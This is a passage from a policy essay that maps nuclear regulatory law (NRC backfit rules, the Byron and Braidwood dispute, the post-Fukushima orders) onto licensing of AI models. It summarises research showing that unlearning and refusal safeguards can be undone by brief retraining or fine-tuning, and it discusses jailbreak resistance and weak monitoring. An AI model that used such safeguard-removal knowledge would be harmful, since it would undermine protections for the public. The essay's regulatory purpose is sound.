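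The NRC must justify the burden of an information request in writing before sending it, unless it only wants to check that a licensee complies with its current licensing basis. The agency kept both the power to request information and this exemption in its newest reactor rules, in *§ 53.1580 Information requests* of the Code of Federal Regulations.

The NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation* explains why the agency questions licensees before issuing an order. When staff spot a potential problem at one or more plants, they use the answers to judge whether it is serious enough for an order. An order issued without that information would apply equally to a licensee with three other safeguards and one with none, and the regulator would struggle to defend it on appeal.

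Regulators usually ask licensees for information before ordering changes, but not always. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the NRC ordered plants to add equipment for extreme external events because it was already persuaded that they needed it. It also requested information under 50.54(f) on matters that varied from plant to plant, such as each site's exposure to earthquakes and floods.

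### Six questions for every licensee

After an unlearning failure, an AI regulator with the same power could send every licensee a letter like this one.

1. Which of your licensed models have you treated with this unlearning method, or with one that works in a similar way? Which of them can the public download?
2. Which statements in your application, your safety case or your later letters to us depend on the unlearning? Please quote them.
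3. What tests of the unlearning did you run before we granted the licence, including any you did not submit? Did any of them involve retraining the model or altering its internal activity?
4. Have you fine-tuned or otherwise changed the model since then, and did you repeat the tests afterwards?
5. Please retrain a copy of the model using the attached procedure, and report its score on hazardous questions before and after.
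6. If the unlearning gave no protection at all, what would still stop a user from getting this knowledge, and what evidence do you have for each remaining safeguard on its own?

The first four questions request records and mostly check the existing licensing basis, so they would need little or no justification under the NRC's approach. Question 5 requires new work, so the regulator should give its reasons. This should not be hard, because 16 or fewer steps of retraining were enough to expose most of the methods that Che and colleagues tested. The regulator could also wait to ask question 5 until it knows which licensees answered "none" to question 1.

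Question 4 is easy to forget. Łucki and colleagues undid all three of the safeguards they tested by training on a thousand unrelated examples. A developer that unlearned hazardous biology in January and fine-tuned the model for better customer service in March may therefore have reversed its own safeguard, without any attack. Question 3 matters most legally, because a company that saw the unlearning fail and left the result out of its application is in a much worse position than one that never checked whether it worked.

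A letter to licensees will not reach others who may be running copies of an open-weight model. They hold no licence and do not have to answer the regulator.

### Reading a licensing basis

Once it has the answers, the regulator can remove the failed safeguard from each licensee's safety argument and check whether the conclusion still follows. The effect of the failure depends on which safeguards remain. As an invented example, suppose one licensee's classifier stops 95 of every 100 skilled attempts to get weapons help, and unlearning spoils nine out of ten of the answers that get through. Then 0.5 attempts in 100 succeed, rising to 5 in 100 if the unlearning turns out to be worthless. For a second licensee with the same unlearning and no classifier, the figure rises from 10 in 100 to all 100.

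The first licensee still has reason for concern. If a user can make ten independent attempts before the company closes the account, the chance of at least one success rises from about 5% to about 40%. A failure in one of several layers is minor only if the remaining layers are good enough on their own. A licensee that has only tested its safeguards together may not know whether they are, which is the reason for question 6.

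Published AI safety arguments are already detailed enough to identify which claims depend on a particular safeguard. The section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several say that harmful misalignment is unlikely or would do little damage, and two say that monitoring and other mitigations would probably catch it. The failure of a monitoring method would weaken the claims about mitigation but would not affect the claim about capabilities.

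A list of claims doesn't show how much the conclusion depends on each one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined this in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

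Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. A regulator that read only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring, and a sworn answer to question 6 would be one way to avoid that.

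Suppose a regulator had licensed these models on the strength of that report. If somebody then showed that the monitoring did not work, the finding of low risk would still hold for now, because it never depended much on monitoring. However, a reason based on limited capability can stop holding. Even if a model's weights stay fixed, people find better ways of using it and connect it to better tools, and a licence may also cover its successors. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic claimed that its finding of very low sabotage risk for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would extend to future models within a stated scope.

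The time available may be short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concerns a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The title of a post from the same month by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, describes a regulator's difficulty quite well. A capability limit can lapse without a broken safeguard or published attack to reveal it, and without any breach by the licensee.

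A regulator can partly protect itself by recording which reason it relied on to grant a licence and which test result would end that reliance. Without that record, it may spend months investigating a failed safeguard that hardly mattered, and not notice when the safeguard begins to matter.

### When a licensee is in breach

If a licensee has not done what its licence requires, the regulator does not need a backfit. The NRC sends a notice of violation, and the licensee must state what it has done to correct the problem, what it will do next and when it will fully comply. If the reply is inadequate, the Code of Federal Regulations allows the agency to issue an order or a demand for information.

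Benowitz and colleagues, in the NRC's 2020 draft guidelines, explain that the compliance exception applies when a licensee has followed a method that the NRC approved for meeting a requirement. The staff have since realised that the method does not meet the requirement, and that they approved it because of an omission or a mistake of fact. The licensee has committed no violation, but the agency can withdraw its approval and insist on the requirement without a full cost-benefit case.

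The NRC set the limits of this exception in the explanation it published with the 1985 rule. A court struck down the rule, but the NRC still relies on the explanation. The exception covers licensees that have failed to meet "known and established standards of the Commission because of omission or mistake of fact". It does not cover "new or modified interpretations of what constitutes compliance", which need a backfit analysis. A regulator that starts to read "reasonable safeguards" more strictly therefore cannot treat all its licensees as non-compliant.

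The limit is meant to stop an agency from treating its own change of mind as a licensee's failure. It is hard to apply because staff who have just discovered a problem tend to feel that the old approval was a mistake.

### Byron and Braidwood

The NRC had this argument with Exelon, which owned the Byron and Braidwood nuclear stations in Illinois. The agency's staff approved an increase in the plants' power in 2001 and, in 2004, new settings for the safety valves on the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the reactor's cooling system. But in October 2015 the NRC told Exelon that the plants did not comply with its regulations. It was worried that a "Condition II" event, a fault that might occur at a plant in an ordinary year, could grow into a more serious one. If emergency pumps started by mistake, they could fill the pressuriser with water, and valves built to release steam might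 then stick open.

The NRC staff used the compliance exception, so they made no cost-benefit case. Exelon appealed in December 2015 and lost. Exelon's *Appeal of NRC Response to Appeal of Backfit Determination* records that the denial, dated 3 May 2016, dealt partly with what the "known and established standard" had been. Exelon made this second appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, with the support of the industry's trade body. The NRC released a new panel's report with its decision in *Response to Exelon Appeal of Backfit Imposed on Braidwood and Byron Stations* (2016).

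The executive director granted the appeal on 15 September 2016, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) reported. The panel had concluded that the staff's 2015 position was a new view of how the valves should perform after passing water, not a correction of an error in the earlier approvals.

The dispute lasted more than eleven months from the backfit letter to the final decision. That is tolerable for a reactor that will run for decades, but an AI developer might have retired the model by then.

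On 29 November 2016 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a stricter test for omissions and mistakes of fact. According to Benowitz and colleagues, the staff must have misperceived facts, relied on or overlooked a flawed analysis, or failed to draw the right inference when they approved the method, even if the licensee made the original error. Professionals in the field must have been likely to regard this as an error by the standards of that time, and somebody must since have got the facts or the analysis right. The error must also be one that would have led the NRC to refuse approval had it known.

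Under this test, the date of an AI licence matters a lot. Suppose a regulator licensed a model in early 2024 because it scored close to random guessing on direct questions about biology. Łucki and colleagues and Deeb and Roger had not yet published their retraining results, and relying on direct questions was fairly normal. The approval looks wrong now but was probably not an error by the standards of the time, so the regulator could not use the compliance exception. If it accepted the same evidence in 2026, it would be ignoring well-known research, and the exception would probably apply. For licences granted between those dates, lawyers would argue about when retraining tests became standard practice. The argument could be long, because professional practice is far less settled in AI than in nuclear engineering.

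Some mistakes are simply factual. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its classifiers had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier, and it revised a past risk rating for chemical and biological misuse as a result, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. If a licence had depended on that classifier working throughout, the regulator would have been wrong about whether it did, and nobody would need to debate how professional standards had changed.

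The Commission made a second change in 2016, when it told its staff to give some consideration to cost in compliance cases, even though the text of the backfit rule still exempts those cases from the cost-benefit analysis. It was responding to *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court held that agencies should generally consider the cost of new regulations unless Congress has indicated otherwise. Under the 2020 draft, a rough estimate may be enough if the problem comes to light within about two years of the approval. After more than ten years, the staff should compare the benefits of compliance with its costs, and the NRC may accept the plant as it is. The Byron and Braidwood approvals were 11 and 14 years old. An AI regulator would need a much shorter scale, since few models stay in service for even two years.

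### Two licences

Suppose two developers used the same unlearning method, RMU, on similar models. The first developer's licence has an outcome-based condition that its model "will not provide" meaningful help with making biological weapons. The second developer's licence has a method-based condition that it must apply RMU before release, using an agreed set of hazardous texts. Researchers then show that a few steps of retraining bring the hazardous knowledge back.

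| What the regulator finds | "Will not provide" licence | "Will apply RMU" licence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts get useful weapons help | Breach | No breach |
| Only retraining brings the knowledge back, and outsiders cannot retrain the model | Probably no breach | No breach |
| Only retraining brings it back, and anyone can download the model | Depends on whether the condition covers altered copies | No breach |
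| The developer used a different set of texts from the one agreed | No breach unless the model gives help | Breach |
| The developer withheld a test that would have changed the decision | Compliance exception probably available | Compliance exception probably available |

The first developer may be in breach even though it was careful, because it promised a result that has not held. The regulator still has to show that this particular model provides the help. If the model is open-weight, the developer will argue that a copy somebody has retrained is no longer its model. That is a reasonable argument if the licence doesn't mention altered copies, so a regulator that grants open-weight licences should state in the condition whether it covers them.

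The first developer also has a defence if the regulator approved RMU as a sufficient way of meeting the condition. The developer can say that it followed an approved method, and the regulator would then have to satisfy the three-part test. Under the NRC's draft guidelines, an approval can be implied, but only if the agency expressly found that the licensee met the requirement, its approval documents discussed the method, and the method was a direct and necessary part of that finding. An outcome-based condition is therefore strongest if the regulator records that it is relying on the promised result, without endorsing a particular method of achieving it.

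The second developer did what it said it would. Unless it applied the method badly or left something important out of its application, the regulator cannot use the compliance exception, because any new requirement would be based on a better understanding of RMU gained after the licence was issued. The regulator would instead have to show that the public lacks adequate protection, or that the gain in safety justifies the cost. The NRC's draft tells staff to ask about adequate protection before compliance, so a regulator facing an urgent danger would not first have to decide whether the developer was in breach.

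Most developers would presumably ask for the second kind of licence, since they already value being able to change their voluntary promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the new version drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Developers would find a promise even less attractive if a regulator could enforce it with little scrutiny of the cost.

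One compromise is a licence condition that ties the promised result to a test. For example, it could require that the model score no more than 35% on a named set of hazardous questions after 1,000 steps of retraining by a stated procedure. Both sides would know the standard from the start, and a breach would be easy to prove. However, a model could pass this test and still be vulnerable to a different attack, which would leave the regulator in the same position as with the second licensee.

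## Adequate protection: when cost may not decide

A regulator copying the NRC's approach could impose a new requirement without weighing the cost if it found that the public would otherwise lack adequate protection. It could do so even if the developer had kept its promise to apply RMU. Because this power depends on what counts as "adequate", campaigners and the NRC's own commissioners have argued over the word since the 1980s.

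### The 1987 ruling

Under the 1985 version of the backfit rule, a backfit did not have to justify its cost if a plant needed it to avoid "undue risk", a phrase the NRC uses interchangeably with a lack of adequate protection. But in the explanation it published with the rule, the NRC wrote that this exception did not extend to new or modified interpretations of undue risk, and its lawyers confirmed this in court. Cost could therefore influence how the NRC defined the standard, although it could not excuse a plant from meeting it.

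Suppose adequate protection has always required a five-metre flood wall, and the NRC comes to think that seven metres is necessary. Under the 1985 rule, the agency would have compared the cost of the extra two metres with the benefit before raising the standard. Once it had raised the standard, no plant could have used the expense as a reason not to comply.

The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the Atomic Energy Act forbade the NRC to consider cost in any backfit. A three-judge federal appeals panel rejected that argument but still struck down the NRC's backfit rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Mikva, 1987).

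The opinion is based on two sections of the Act. Under section 182(a), the NRC must ensure that the use of nuclear material provides adequate protection to public health and safety. Under section 161, it may issue rules and orders that it considers necessary or desirable to protect health or minimise danger to life and property.

Section 182(a) does not mention cost. Mikva accepted that this was not decisive, because "adequate" implies some discretion and the NRC might reasonably think that cost falls within it. But he noted that Congress had written cost-benefit tests into other laws since the Flood Control Act of 1936, so it knew how to require one. When Congress opened the nuclear industry to private companies in 1954, it set up a strict system of regulation, and nobody in the recorded debates suggested that cost should count. In 1974 a senator asked the Atomic Energy Commission's director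 of regulation whether cost ever stood in the way of new safety devices. The director replied that the first decision concerned safety and that "If it costs additional money, it costs additional money."

Earlier cases supported the same conclusion. In 1961 three unions challenged a permit to build a reactor because the agency had not yet found that the plant would be safe to run. They feared that the agency would struggle to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent heavily on the plant. The Supreme Court answered that the company was building at its own risk and that the agency could not take the investment into account. In a 1973 case about Maine Yankee, the agency itself held that a reactor is "no safer because it is needed". Mikva admitted that the Supreme Court's decision was narrower than the principle he drew from it. Even the narrow version is useful to an AI regulator,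 since a developer whose safeguard has failed will probably first cite what it spent on training.

The court concluded that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, or when it applies that standard to a particular plant, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". But adequate protection is not zero risk, so plants can nearly always be made safer than it requires. Section 182(a) already obliges the NRC to ensure adequate protection, so section 161 must give it the power to go further. Mikva reasoned that because the NRC doesn't have to use this extra power at all, it may choose to use it only where the benefits justify the costs.

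Judge Williams, who wrote separately, gave a more practical reason for considering cost beyond what adequate protection requires. Some safety features are cheap to design into a new plant but very expensive to add to an old one. If the NRC could never consider cost, it would have to require such a feature everywhere, which might force older plants to close, or require it nowhere, and people living near new plants would lose a cheap improvement. Filtering an AI model's training data is a feature of this kind, since it is cheap before training and impossible afterwards.

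Williams did not join the majority's reading of section 182(a). He thought the court had no need to rule on it because the NRC had never claimed that it could consider cost in setting adequate protection under that section. He also imagined an energy shortage so severe that closing reactors would kill more people than a safety measure would save. In that case, a regulator that could not consider cost would do harm.

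This worry has some force for AI, because security teams use capable models to find software flaws before attackers do, and withdrawing a model can therefore make people less safe. A regulator could answer part of the objection without considering financial cost, by asking whether the public would be safer overall after the change. It is unclear whether the Atomic Energy Act would permit even that comparison, given the 1973 decision that a reactor's benefits have no bearing on how safe it is.

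The court struck down the whole rule. Mikva conceded that the rule could be read as lawful, but he found its text so vague that he suspected the NRC had made it vague on purpose.

### The 1988 rule and the 1989 ruling

The NRC's revised rule has separate exceptions for applying the adequate protection standard, in 10 CFR § 50.109(a)(4)(ii), and for changing it, in § 50.109(a)(4)(iii). If new research shows that a river floods higher than anyone thought, the plant beside it may need a taller wall to provide the protection already expected of it, and the NRC would use (a)(4)(ii). If the NRC decides that all plants should withstand rarer floods than before, it is redefining adequate protection and would use (a)(4)(iii).

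Under paragraph (a)(5), the Commission "shall always" require a backfit that it finds necessary for adequate protection, however expensive the fix. But the duty begins only once the Commission has made that finding, and § 50.109 sets no deadline for considering whether a backfit is necessary. A regulator reluctant to confront a large company can therefore put off the duty by never considering the question in writing.

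Paragraph (a)(7) allows cost to be considered later, when a method has to be chosen. Suppose an AI regulator finds that a hosted model gives dangerous help to anyone with an account. The developer could ordinarily choose whether to add a classifier, restrict biology questions to vetted customers, or withdraw the model. If the regulator had good reason to prescribe the method instead, it could choose the cheaper of two that both restored adequate protection. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues compared differ more than fortyfold in running cost, but the regulator could not accept a cheap one that left the public below the required level of protection.

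The Union of Concerned Scientists went back to court, arguing that the NRC could still let cost influence its view of what was adequate unless it published objective criteria for telling necessary measures from optional ones. Mikva (1989), again writing for the court in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, this time upheld the rule. Congress had neither defined adequate protection nor told the NRC to define it. Because technology changes and plants differ, the agency could use its technical judgement to decide case by case what the standard required. The Union had also weakened its argument by conceding in a brief that the standard has to evolve.

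The court did not think that this left the NRC with unlimited discretion. The agency presumes that a plant has adequate protection if it complies with the regulations and guidance, but new information can overcome that presumption. The NRC can therefore usually rely on its extensive reactor regulations, and needs to judge adequacy directly only when there is a problem with them.

The ruling covered only the text of the rule, so opponents can still challenge particular uses of it. Mikva also pointed out that members of the public can petition the NRC at any time to impose a backfit. Under an AI version of the rule, researchers who broke a safeguard could file such a petition.

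### The Fukushima orders

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. Operators could no longer cool three reactors, and the fuel was damaged. They also lacked reliable readings of the water level in the spent fuel pools, and they diverted helicopters and water cannons to refill pools that later analysis suggested had not run dry.

In its July report, an NRC task force argued that the accident justified redefining adequate protection to cover unlikely disasters with very serious consequences. This would have exempted its recommendations as a group from the cost test. In December 2011 the commissioners declined to adopt the new definition, which four of the five called premature, according to Senator Markey's office. In *NRC's Post-Fukushima Response*, the Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the plan to assess each requirement separately,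 fearing that it could lead to years of inaction.

Borchardt (2012) proposed three orders that February in the staff paper SECY-12-0025, *Proposed Orders and Requests for Information in Response to Lessons Learned*. The staff wanted to issue all three by redefining adequate protection. As a fallback, Borchardt suggested that the Commission could exempt the orders from the backfit rule, as it had done only once before, for a 2009 rule on aircraft crashing into new reactors.

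The commissioners approved the orders on 9 March 2012 but changed their legal grounds, as Nuclear News (2012) reported.

| Order | Ground the staff proposed | Ground the Commission adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies and protected equipment to keep fuel cool after an extreme event | Redefining adequate protection | Necessary to ensure adequate protection |
| Reliable hardened vents, for boiling water reactors with two older containment designs | Redefining adequate protection | Necessary to ensure adequate protection |
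| Instruments that show the water level in spent fuel pools | Redefining adequate protection | None of the exceptions; exempted from the backfit rule |

Ostendorff (2012), in *Commissioner Ostendorff's Comments on SECY-12-0025*, gave reasoning that matches this result. He agreed that the first two orders concerned adequate protection but denied that the NRC was "raising the bar". He said the agency had generally redefined adequate protection through industry-wide rules. When an unexpected event showed that compliance was not enough, he said, it had used orders to ensure the protection it already expected, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wanted any redefinition to wait for a rulemaking, where the public and the NRC's advisory committee could comment.

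He treated the pool instruments differently because their absence at Fukushima had not caused any release of radiation. He knew from his years in naval nuclear propulsion that poor instruments could confuse and distract operators, so he thought plants should have better ones. But he did not think the public lacked adequate protection without them. The staff had not shown that the instruments would pass the cost test either, so the exemption was the only remaining way to require them.

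The chairman disagreed and approved all three orders as matters of adequate protection because, in his view, society will not accept any nuclear accident that harms people or the environment (Jaczko, 2012, *Chairman Jaczko's Comments on SECY-12-0025*). Commissioner Kristine Svinicki voted against using adequate protection as the ground for any of them, according to NIRS (2012), a letter in which the Nuclear Information and Resource Service and other advocacy groups opposed her reappointment.

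In the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation* (2012), the Commission admitted that it did not have enough information for a full backfit analysis. It granted an exemption, which it called highly exceptional, citing its qualitative judgment that the instruments would significantly improve safety, Congress's wish for speed, and the broad support for acting soon. It could do this because the cost test for requirements beyond adequate protection comes from the NRC's own regulation. The 1987 ruling allows the agency to weigh costs for those requirements but does not oblige it to.

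The orders that did rest on adequate protection took effect immediately, yet the NRC gave existing plants until the end of 2016 to comply in full and let them keep running. If the equipment was necessary for adequate protection, the public seemingly lacked that protection until the plants installed it. The agency answered that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that the plants posed no imminent threat. That is defensible, because a risk that is tolerable for a few years may not be tolerable for thirty. An AI regulator could not use the same timetable, because most models would be retired before the deadline.

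The dispute ended in a narrower programme than the task force had wanted. Jaczko had warned in 2012 that the letters asking plants to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards did not require any improvements. By 2015 the agency was arguing over whether plants had to update their designs to match the new figures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Four Years after Fukushima* reported that senior managers had formally objected to a proposal not to require these updates.

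In 2019 the NRC turned the orders on cooling strategies and pool instruments into a permanent regulation, § 50.155. The staff's draft would also have required plants to protect the backup equipment against flood and earthquake hazards recalculated using the latest science. The commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement and leave those hazards to plant-by-plant review.

### Whether "adequate" means anything

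The campaigners who lost in 1989 had a serious point. If nobody can say in advance what protection is adequate, a regulator can avoid the cost test by calling any measure necessary, or avoid a fight by calling none necessary, which would leave the exception with no effect.

The NRC's record partly supports both halves of this objection. The agency issued many of its generic backfits after 1985 without a cost-benefit analysis. In 2012 the staff and the commissioners gave different legal grounds, within three weeks of each other, for requiring the same pool instruments, and most of the changes to the orders were to the wording about adequate protection. On the other side, the commissioners declined in 2011 to treat the task force's package as a matter of adequate protection, and in 2019 they declined to require the whole industry to prepare for the recalculated hazards. The task force itself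 seems to have thought the concept needed work, since the first item on the NRC's list of its recommendations is a logical and coherent framework for adequate protection.

The legal reply is that courts have accepted case-by-case judgement, within limits. The agency must declare its finding and document its reasons, a plant owner can appeal, and a court can overturn a particular use of the exception. Safety decisions in medicine and aviation also depend on words like "safe" that no formula defines. The Fukushima votes can even be read in the NRC's favour, because a commissioner willing to stretch the exception would have had no reason to exclude the pool instruments from it.

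That reply works better for reactors than it would for AI. The 1989 court relied on Part 50 of the NRC's regulations as background for judging adequacy, and an AI regulator would begin without comparable regulations. If a new statute required "reasonable safeguards" and there were no accepted test methods, the regulator and the developer would have little shared basis for arguing about what that meant.

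In 1989, courts deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A word such as "adequate" may still count as a deliberate grant of discretion, so the nuclear rulings would probably survive, but a new agency should expect closer review by courts. Mikva inferred from Congress's silence that cost was excluded. After *Michigan v. EPA*, the 2015 decision that led the NRC to reconsider costs in compliance cases, a court might draw the opposite inference from a vaguely worded AI law. Legislators who want a minimum level of protection that ignores cost should say so in the law.

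### When failed refusal training justifies the exception

The table applies the nuclear distinctions to what an investigation might find after a developer's refusals turn out to be easy to remove.

| What the regulator finds | Ground available |
|---|---|
| Anyone with an account can get accurate weapons help that a novice could use, and nothing else blocks it | Adequate protection, and the regulator must act |
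| The refusals fail, but a tested classifier stops nearly all of the dangerous answers | Cost test |
| The model complies, but experts find its answers wrong or no better than a web search | None yet |
| A paper shows the failure only in another company's much smaller model | None yet; an information demand |
| The developer keeps too few records for investigators to trace misuse | Usually the cost test |
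| Another company has invented a better safeguard, and the licensee's still works as described | Cost test |

The first row can apply before anyone has attempted an attack. When the NRC issued its orders after Fukushima, no US plant had suffered a similar accident, and the agency still thought one unlikely. But it had learned that its existing requirements would not be enough if one happened. A demonstration on the licensee's own model would give an AI regulator similar knowledge, and would be more direct evidence than an accident at a foreign plant.

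Poor record-keeping resembles the pool instruments. Good logs would help investigators respond to an incident, and a regulator may be right to want them. But their absence does not itself give anyone instructions for making a weapon, so a regulator following Ostendorff's reasoning would need a cost justification or an exemption. This would change if the developer relied on its logs to find and ban dangerous users, because monitoring would then be one of the safeguards protecting the public.

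The regulator should also say how severe the harm is. Failing to refuse requests for insults or pirated films is a nuisance, but it would not bring a licensee below any sensible floor, even if the failure rate were the same as for weapons.

Redefining adequate protection would suit a different kind of discovery. Suppose a regulator has accepted safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break, on the assumption that few people have the skill. The automated technique that the UK's AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 suggests that attackers may eventually need much less skill. Every licensee's safeguards could then perform as described and still be too weak. Raising the required level of protection would affect all licensees, including those whose models nobody has yet broken, and Ostendorff's case for doing this through a public rulemaking is fairly persuasive. If the danger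 were urgent, the regulator could issue orders first and hold the rulemaking afterwards.

### Where to set the floor

All of this would be easier if the regulator had decided what counts as adequate protection before a safeguard failed. It could do so in at least three ways, and each would treat the same failure differently.

The regulator might set a numerical risk limit, requiring that a licensed model add no more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. It would check a model by multiplying the number of serious attempts attackers would make with it each year by how much the model raises each attempt's chance of success.

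Suppose everyone agrees that the model, without its refusals, multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 4.7. That is the AI Security Institute's figure for writing a feasible virus protocol, so applying it to a whole attack probably overstates the model's effect. If there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without the model, the added risk is about 7% a year, which is over 700 times the limit. If there is one attempt every five years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model, the added risk is about 1 in 135,000 a year, which is well within the limit. Nobody knows which set of assumptions is closer to the truth.

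A numerical limit makes public how much risk the regulator accepts. But the NRC said in 1988 that, given the state of the art, it would not base backfit decisions solely on numerical risk estimates, even though it was regulating pumps and valves whose failures engineers could count. For AI, a numerical limit is better used to guide other standards than to test individual licensees.

**A capability threshold with required safeguards.** The regulator would decide in advance how strong the safeguards must be for a model above a certain level of capability. For example, if novices using the model plan a biological attack markedly better than novices with only the internet, its safeguards must withstand skilled testers looking for a universal jailbreak for at least 40 hours. A hosted model would clearly fail if its refusals could be bypassed in ten minutes and it had no other safeguards. The regulator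 could apply this rule without estimating how many terrorists there are.

The required strength has to be short of perfection. No system that the AI Security Institute has tested would meet a floor of "no jailbreaks", and the nuclear rulings do not require zero risk. The regulator would still have to explain why it chose 40 hours over 10, and under the 1987 reasoning it could not justify choosing 10 by saying that developers cannot afford more. Measuring capability is the other weak point, and METR's staff already find it increasingly hard for AI research tasks.

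**The level assumed at licensing.** The regulator could instead ask whether the public is still as well protected as the regulator believed when it granted the licence. The NRC similarly presumes that a compliant plant is safe until new information shows otherwise. This test needs no new standard, and a developer could hardly complain of surprise at being held to its own safety case.

A floor set at the level of protection assumed at licensing would, however, treat developers unevenly. A developer that reported impressive test results would face a higher floor than one that wrote a vague application, which would give future applicants a reason to be vague. The assumed level may also have been impossible from the start. If a regulator wrongly believed in early 2024 that unlearning had completely removed a model's knowledge of pathogens, the developer could not restore a level of protection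 the model never had. The floor would also stay the same as the danger grew, so a safeguard that kept working as described would always pass, however capable the model behind it became.

The capability threshold looks like the best of the three for new licences, mainly because a tester can check it within days. The level assumed at licensing is a reasonable fallback for licences granted before the regulator had set any threshold. The legal ground also depends on when the regulator sets the threshold. If the threshold already exists when the refusals fail, the regulator only has to show that this model no longer meets it, which is the ordinary adequate-protection exception. If the regulator sets the threshold in response to the failure, it is redefining adequate protection for every licensee during a dispute with one of them.

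## The cost-benefit test, with worked numbers

If a licensee has kept its promises and the public still has adequate protection, a regulator copying the NRC can impose a new requirement only if it shows that the requirement is worth the money. An AI regulator would often be in this position, for example when a licensee's refusals fail but its classifier still stops nearly all of the dangerous answers. The NRC has applied this test for decades. In one of its most contested cases, over filters for reactor vents, the staff's calculations did not support what the staff wanted to do.

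### Two requirements in one paragraph

Paragraph (a)(3) of the backfit rule requires both a substantial increase in protection and a justified cost. A $10,000 measure that prevented $20,000 of harm would justify its cost, but the NRC would ordinarily reject it because the increase in protection would be too small.

In 1993 the Commission defined "substantial" as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree", according to *Evaluation of Options*, the NRC staff's November 2012 analysis of the vents. The Commission did not want the word to block worthwhile improvements, and it allowed arguments that can't be quantified, such as consistency with international standards. The costs need only be "justified in view of" the added protection. The staff took this to mean that the agency could act even when the calculated costs exceeded the calculated benefits.

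To judge whether a gain is substantial, NRC staff usually start from the agency's safety goals. Under these goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, with a similar limit for fatal cancer. If a reactor is already far below both limits, even a large percentage cut in its risk may not count as substantial.

No AI regulator has goals like these, so a regulator would need another way to judge whether a safety gain is substantial. Suppose skilled attackers succeed in 5 of every 100 attempts to get weapons help from a model. Using a new classifier to reduce this to 4 would probably not be a substantial gain, but reducing it to 0.5 looks like one. If almost nobody makes a serious attempt, though, even a tenfold improvement prevents very little, and a regulator following the NRC would have to consider that too.

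### The nine factors

Paragraph (c) of the rule lists what the Commission considers in making both findings. The table sets each factor beside a possible AI counterpart.

| Factor in the nuclear rule | Possible counterpart for an AI licensee |
|---|---|
| 1. The specific objectives | Stop people with ordinary accounts from getting weapons help |
| 2. What the licensee would have to do | Train and run a new classifier, and review suspicious accounts |
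| 3. Change in public risk from an accidental release of radioactive material | Change in the chance of an attack that the model helped to bring about |
| 4. Radiation exposure of employees | Almost none, apart from the strain on staff who read disturbing conversations |
| 5. Installation and continuing costs, including downtime or construction delay | Development, computing power, and sales lost while the model is offline |
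| 6. Safety effects of added complexity, and the fit with existing requirements | Whether the classifier also blocks people who defend against attacks |
| 7. Burden on the NRC's own resources | Expert testers to check that the new safeguard works |
| 8. Differences in facility type, design or age | Whether the model is hosted or open-weight, and how soon the company will retire it |
| 9. Whether the backfit is interim or final | Whether the measure is a stopgap until a better safeguard is ready |

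The Commission considers the information available on each factor "as may be appropriate", so it does not have to produce nine numbers. It also has to consider how to schedule the backfit around other regulatory work at the plant. The NRC's executive director for operations, or a delegate, approves every analysis. Under paragraph (d) of the backfit rule, the agency will not withhold a licensing action while a backfit analysis is pending. An AI regulator with the same provision could not delay a developer's next model to speed up a dispute about the current one.

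Two of the factors need rewriting for AI. Factor 3 covers only accidental releases, while the main danger from a failed refusal safeguard is deliberate misuse. Factor 5 suits a power station better than a service with millions of users, because paragraph (a)(3) counts costs "for that facility". If a classifier wrongly turned away biologists, the company would record only the lost subscriptions, while the biologists would lose much more. The rule lets the Commission consider any other relevant information, but an AI rule should explicitly include losses to users.

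### The price of a person-rem

The NRC compares safety benefits with costs by assigning a dollar value to radiation dose. A rem measures the dose one person receives, and a person-rem measures the total dose across a population. If 1,000 people receive 2 rem each, their collective dose is 2,000 person-rem. To value one person-rem, the agency multiplies the value of a statistical life by the estimated chance that a person-rem will cause a fatal cancer.

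The value of a statistical life is the amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, scaled up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is not the price of any particular person's life.

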